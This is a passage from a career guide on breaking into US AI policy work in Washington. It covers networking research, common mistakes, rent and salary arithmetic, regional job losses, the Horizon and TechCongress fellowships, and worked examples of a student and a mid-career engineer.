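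Guests did not mix very much, according to the paper, but its numbers allow a less gloomy reading. The average guest had about 14 encounters. If a third of the room were the guest's friends, and each friend was two to three times as likely as anyone else to end up talking to the guest, five to seven of those encounters were with people who weren't already friends. This estimate is rough, but meeting five new people in 80 minutes is a decent result.

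The guests with the fewest friends at the party met the most strangers, so a newcomer who knows nobody has a small advantage, and someone with friends in Washington may do better to go alone. Guests were also about five times as likely to start talking to someone if both were already talking to the same third person, partly because they were standing close together. Joining a group that includes one acquaintance is therefore a good way to meet the others. Talking to old acquaintances is useful too. Morris told Columbia Business School that mixers are very good for turning acquaintances into friends. This may matter more in policy, where people want to know someone before recommending them.

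None of these studies followed people from a Washington event to a policy job. Everyone in Granovetter's sample had changed jobs, so it can't show how many people asked their acquaintances for help without success. Success stories about networking have the same problem. Gordon has never met anyone who considers talking to interns an imposition, but people who do probably don't answer emails asking them to talk.

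### Common mistakes

Some people attend many events but never write to anyone they meet, so they never have a second conversation. A simple remedy is to send follow-up messages after one event before registering for the next, even if that means attending fewer events.

Asking for a job too soon usually ends the conversation, with the contact politely suggesting the website or offering to keep a résumé on file. It works better to mention an interest in a certain kind of role and ask how the office recruits, as the Senate Employment Office recommends. Many Senate offices refuse unsolicited calls, emails and visits once they have advertised a vacancy, so it is better to get to know them before then.

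Technical experts are especially prone to lecturing staffers. If the expert has talked for ten minutes and the staffer has stopped asking questions, that is a warning sign. Washington is also fairly hierarchical, and bluntness that would pass for honesty at a software company can seem rude there. Ruiz probably knows far more about servers than the staffer does, but the staffer knows which amendment has a chance, so she should ask what he needs before explaining anything. She can send a one-page technical explanation afterwards if he needs one.

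After a good conversation, a contact may offer to pass a newcomer's writing on to a colleague, so it helps to have some ready. Brundage, in *FAQs and general advice on AI policy*, calls written output "in some sense the currency of AI policy", because no formal credential proves that someone would be useful. Gordon recommends working hard on one or two pieces that resemble the work in the job. For a think tank, this often means a policy brief or blog post. For the Hill, a good letter to a constituent is more useful than a ten-page research paper. A policy memo suits nearly every employer, and anyone can write one at home. Ruiz could write two pages on three ways to check a chip's location and ask her new contacts what she has missed.

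The last mistake is to know only one political or intellectual circle. This is hard to notice from inside, because everyone is friendly and each introduction leads to another. Two signs are that new contacts keep suggesting people the newcomer has already met, and that they all have the same main worry about AI. By Granovetter's reasoning, the newcomer also hears less news through such a network, since its members mostly hear the same things.

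This is a particular risk for people who enter the field through Horizon. Even if Horizon is right that its fellowship has no policy agenda, newcomers who meet people only through its programmes will have trouble judging Politico's criticism of the network and may not notice when a staffer is wary of their tie to Horizon.

One way to avoid a one-sided network is to add each contact's party, employer and main concern about AI to the notes. If most of the entries look alike, it helps to go to the next few events at a different group, such as the R Street Institute or the Center for Democracy and Technology. Someone who wants a job on the Hill will probably have to pick a party, but can still have coffee with people from the other one. It also helps to end some coffee chats by asking, "Who disagrees with you about this, and would be worth talking to?"

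## The costs, and whether to move to Washington

### The hours

Someone who goes to two three-hour events a week spends about 156 hours on them in six months, or almost four full working weeks, not counting travel. Writing to two people after each of the 52 events, at half an hour a message, would take another 52 hours. Most of these events are free, but a parent who pays a babysitter $25 an hour would spend $3,900 to attend them all.

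The same 156 hours could be used quite differently. According to 80,000 Hours, 20 to 30 coffee chats are not unusual for someone breaking into a new corner of Washington. If each takes two hours, including preparation and notes, 25 of them take 50 hours, and one event every two weeks takes another 39. That leaves 67 hours, enough for two careful policy memos, or for one memo and a six-day course on AI governance from BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that 80,000 Hours recommends. Someone who follows this plan will meet fewer people at receptions, but will have a proper conversation with 25 people and some writing to show them.

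### Rent and pay

The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) publishes a Fair Market Rent, which includes utilities, for modest housing in every part of the country. HUD aims for the 40th percentile of what recent movers pay, so more than half of them pay more. HUD's *FY 2026 Schedule of Metropolitan & Non-Metropolitan Fair Market Rents*, which covers the year to September 2026, lists $1,953 a month for a studio in the Washington area and $2,246 for a two-bedroom flat.

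The lowest salary the House allows is $45,000. A staff assistant, usually the most junior employee in an office, earned a median of $61,643 in 2025 (in 2026 dollars), according to the Congressional Research Service's *Staff Pay, Selected Positions in House Member Offices, 2001-2025* (2026). Early-career fellows at Horizon and TechCongress receive the equivalent of $78,000 a year. The table gives housing costs as a share of each salary before tax.

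| Housing | Monthly cost per person | $45,000 | $61,643 | $78,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studio | $1,953 | 52% | 38% | 30% |
| One-bedroom | $2,015 | 54% | 39% | 31% |
| Half of a two-bedroom | $1,123 | 30% | 22% | 17% |
| Quarter of a four-bedroom | $833 | 22% | 16% | 13% |

A common rule is to spend no more than 30 percent of income on housing. The National Low Income Housing Coalition's *Out of Reach* (2026) calculates that a household needs $89,840 a year to rent a two-bedroom flat. Two staff assistants on median pay earn about $123,000 together. By the 30 percent rule, a typical staff assistant needs a flatmate, and someone on the House minimum can only just afford half the rent on a two-bedroom.

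The median is probably a little higher than a beginner would earn, because the Research Service counted only people who had held the same job in the same office for the whole year. It also included staff in members' home districts as well as in Washington. The $78,000 is a poor guide to ordinary junior pay at think tanks, because Horizon pays its fellows itself.

The House publishes what it pays each staffer, so anyone with an offer can look up what the office paid the last person in the job. In Roll Call's *Can knowledge be power?* (2026), former staffer David Tennent says he worked at one office for two years without asking for a raise, then saw the data and realised he could have earned much more. He now runs an app that shows staffers the average salary for their position.

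Moving without a job is the expensive option. Six months' rent for half of a two-bedroom apartment is $6,738. At a guess of $1,200 a month for food, transport, health insurance and everything else, the total is about $13,900. If a four-day visit costs $1,200 for travel and a cheap hotel, the same money would pay for 11 visits.

### The case for moving

Most federal policymaking jobs are in or near Washington, and few are fully remote. 80,000 Hours tells readers to expect in-person office work and to be willing to live in the city or travel there regularly. TechCongress' *Application & Fellowship Resources* rules out remote participation because fellows have to be present for committee hearings and floor votes. Anyone who wants this kind of job will have to move eventually, so they only need to decide when.

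Living in Washington also makes it easier to meet people. A resident can meet for coffee at a day's notice, go to the same gathering every month and run into panellists from recent events. Someone who visits twice a year can do very little of this. 80,000 Hours adds that officials often make decisions in informal conversations, which people outside the city rarely hear.

But moving to Washington isn't enough to get into some of the best events. On January 29, 2026, TechCongress introduced its 16 new fellows to congressional offices at a reception on Capitol Hill, where some of the staffers were looking for a fellow to host.

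### The case against moving early

The job market is a serious worry. The Washington area lost about 103,900 jobs between January 2025 and January 2026, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics figures in the Washington Examiner's *DC region saw the most lost jobs in US last year* (2026). That was 3.1 percent of employment and the largest fall in the country, and it came during deep cuts to the federal workforce. Unemployment in the metropolitan area rose from 3.4 to 4.4 percent over the same year, according to ARLnow's *Year over year county joblessness up nearly 55 in latest monthly data* (2026).

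Unemployment varies across the region. For February 2026, the D.C. Department of Employment Services (2026) reported a rate of 5.7 percent in the division that includes the city and 4.2 percent in the surrounding suburbs. By June the rate was only 3.1 percent in Arlington, across the river from Washington, and 3.6 percent in Fairfax County, according to ALXnow's *Alexandria regional unemployment totals still well above Biden era figures* (2026). Within the city, government jobs fell the most. ARLnow (2026) reported in August that Washington had 25,704 fewer of them in early 2026 than a year before, a drop of 11 percent.

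These figures cover all kinds of work, and a net loss of jobs is weak evidence of how many vacancies there are in AI policy, which could be growing while the rest of government shrinks. Still, many of the people who lost federal jobs have government experience, and a newcomer will probably compete with some of them. A job-seeker would learn more by spending a month counting the advertised openings they could plausibly get. Congress also has its own hiring cycle, and the change of majority in the House should make the next few months better for Democratic job-seekers than for Republican ones.

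Anne Meeker, a former staffer who is now managing director of the POPVOX Foundation, told Roll Call that low entry-level salaries make it hard for people from less traditional backgrounds to get started, including those who support children or parents. A move is also much harder to reverse when it involves a partner's job or a child's school.

Most federal jobs require US citizenship. Some congressional offices can hire green card holders, though 80,000 Hours warns that these jobs are even harder for them to get. Many think tanks are open to non-citizens. TechCongress accepts only citizens and people covered by DACA, a programme for immigrants who arrived as children. According to the recruiting notice *Want to work on US emerging tech policy?*, Horizon opened its 2025 fellowship to citizens, green card holders and foreign students on OPT, a temporary work permission linked to a US degree.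 Applicants should check the current rules before making plans. Some national security jobs also require a security clearance, which can take many months, so it would be unwise to move to Washington and wait for one.

80,000 Hours suggests research or technical governance for people who dislike Washington's culture of status and networking. Horizon, though, says introverts can do well in policy. This seems right for people who find crowds tiring but enjoy one-on-one conversations about a shared subject, since coffee chats and memos suit them. It is less reassuring for someone who hates asking strangers for help.

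State government is another option. 80,000 Hours recommends California, New York, Texas, Florida and Washington state, because states act faster than the federal government and their jobs attract fewer applicants. Living costs can also be far lower. HUD puts the monthly rent for a one-bedroom in Tallahassee, Florida's capital, at $1,204, about $800 less than in Washington, D.C. The main risk is that Congress could override state AI laws and undo much of the work.

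### Programmes that cover some of the cost

Several programmes pay people to try policy work, or at least to visit. The 2026 deadlines have all passed.

| Programme | Dates | Place | Money | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon workshop | August 21–23, 2026 | Washington | Travel and lodging | June 21, 2026 |
| Horizon Career Accelerator | September 2026 to May 2027 | Remote | Up to $100,000, on request | June 21, 2026 |
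| Horizon Fellowship | Training from January 2027; placement from about summer, for 6 or 12 months | Remote training, then Washington | $78,000, $130,000 or at least $190,000 a year, depending on experience | August 30, 2026 |
| TechCongress | January to October 2027, or to December for senior fellows | Washington | $78,000 or $100,600 a year | Late June 2026 |

TechCongress will next take applications in summer 2027, for fellowships that start in January 2028. If Horizon keeps to its 2026 calendar, its next deadlines will be in June and August 2027.

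The workshop is the easiest to try, since the first application took about 15 minutes. Nearly all 42 participants in 2025 were enthusiastic, but that doesn't show how many of them got policy jobs, and Harvard's notice lists their later employers without giving numbers. A fair test would compare participants with applicants who only just missed a place, a year or two later.

The Career Accelerator takes much less time than attending two events a week for six months. The La Follette School lists four to six weeks of optional training at up to five hours a week, and usually less than two hours a week for everything else, which comes to about 110 hours at most over nine months. Participants get a mentor and introductions to hiring managers. They can also request money to support them in an unpaid or badly paid policy role, or to move to Washington for a specific opportunity. Horizon decides on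 each request and can't sponsor visas.

The Horizon Fellowship lets people keep their current job through the first three months of training. Fellows then look for a placement with Horizon's help between April and May, and receive up to $3,000 towards relocation. Binghamton University notes that junior fellows, who typically have less than three years' experience, can work only in think tanks. TechCongress turns away recent graduates who have only a bachelor's degree and no full-time work experience. So a new graduate who wants to work on the Hill will probably have to start with an internship or an ordinary entry-level job.

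TechCongress pays up to $2,000 towards relocation and another $2,000 towards the first month's accommodation. Its higher stipend is for people with at least eight years' experience, according to America's Future's *TechCongress Congressional Innovation Fellow* (2026).

Fellows seem to do well after the fellowships, even allowing for how carefully they were selected. Horizon says over 90 percent of its alumni moved into full-time policy and government roles. At TechCongress, about a third stay in government, a third join think tanks or other civil society groups, and a third return to industry in jobs closer to policy. Of its more than 130 fellows, 35 have become congressional staffers.

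### When to take the next step

It makes sense for a newcomer to start at home, with webcasts and cold messages. Curiosity is reason enough to do this, and 30 hours is enough to watch three hearings, write to ten people and draft a two-page memo. Someone who is bored by the third hearing will have learned that without spending any money. If the subject is still interesting and a few of the people who replied think the newcomer's background would be useful, a visit is worth considering.

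It makes sense to go for three or four days while Congress is in session, and to book only after four or five people have agreed to meet. Those meetings justify the fare, and events can fill the evenings. If nobody agrees, it is better to save the money for later, and the messages asking to meet probably need work.

A funded short programme requires much less justification, because the organiser pays and the application is quick. Applying makes sense even before a first visit. A rejection is only weak evidence about the applicant, since these programmes have few places.

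An internship or fellowship takes months and may mean leaving a job. Before taking one, a person should have done some policy work, enjoyed it, and heard from someone in the field that it was useful. Excitement after a workshop is not enough. It also helps if a university or employer will hold their place.

A job offer is the usual reason to move permanently, but not every offer justifies it. 80,000 Hours generally advises against a low-level civil service job as a first step into AI policy, because promotion to a senior role takes so long. Someone who moves without an offer should already be getting interviews, have at least six months' living costs saved and have set a date for going home.

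### A student with a free summer

Ben studies computer science in Michigan and has nothing planned for summer 2027. Over the winter he watches hearings, writes a memo and applies for internships with his representative and both Michigan senators. He visits Washington during his spring break if Congress is in session and enough people agree to meet him.

If one of the offices takes him for ten weeks, a quarter of the rent on a four-bedroom would cost him about $1,900, and other spending at $1,200 a month would add about $2,800. If he can afford what remains after the office's pay, he should go. He has few commitments, and ten weeks in an office will teach him far more about the work than a summer of receptions.

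If no office takes him, Ben should not rent a room in Washington just to attend events. He can take a summer job in Michigan, spend his evenings on coffee chats by video and write a second memo. He can also apply for Horizon's workshop if it runs again, since past participants have included undergraduates. TechCongress will not take him straight after his bachelor's degree, but Horizon's junior fellowship might.

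### An engineer with a family in Texas

Ruth is a US citizen who has designed chips in Austin for 12 years. She earns $180,000, her husband works nearby and they have two children at school. A year at TechCongress would cut her salary by $79,400 and a studio in Washington would cost $23,436, so the year would cost the family about $103,000 before tax, flights home and relocation support. At Horizon's $130,000 level, the year would cost them about $73,000 on the same basis, and Horizon's $17,000 benefits stipend would partly replace her employer's benefits.

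If Ruth's family moved with her, her husband would also need to find work, in a region that has just lost 3 percent of its jobs. HUD's rent for a three-bedroom is $2,835 a month, which requires a household income of $113,400 under the 30 percent rule, but the median House legislative assistant earns $80,110.

Ruth should stay in Austin for now. She can talk to staffers by phone, visit Washington once or twice in 2027, and apply for the Career Accelerator if it reopens, most of which would fit around her job. The Texas legislature also meets in Austin, for up to 140 days from January 2027, so she can attend hearings there without traveling. If she enjoys them, a state job might suit her better than a federal one.

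A fellowship becomes reasonable for her once a staffer or researcher has used something she wrote, her employer has agreed to take her back, and her husband is willing to manage alone for a year. The children can stay at their school until she has a permanent offer.
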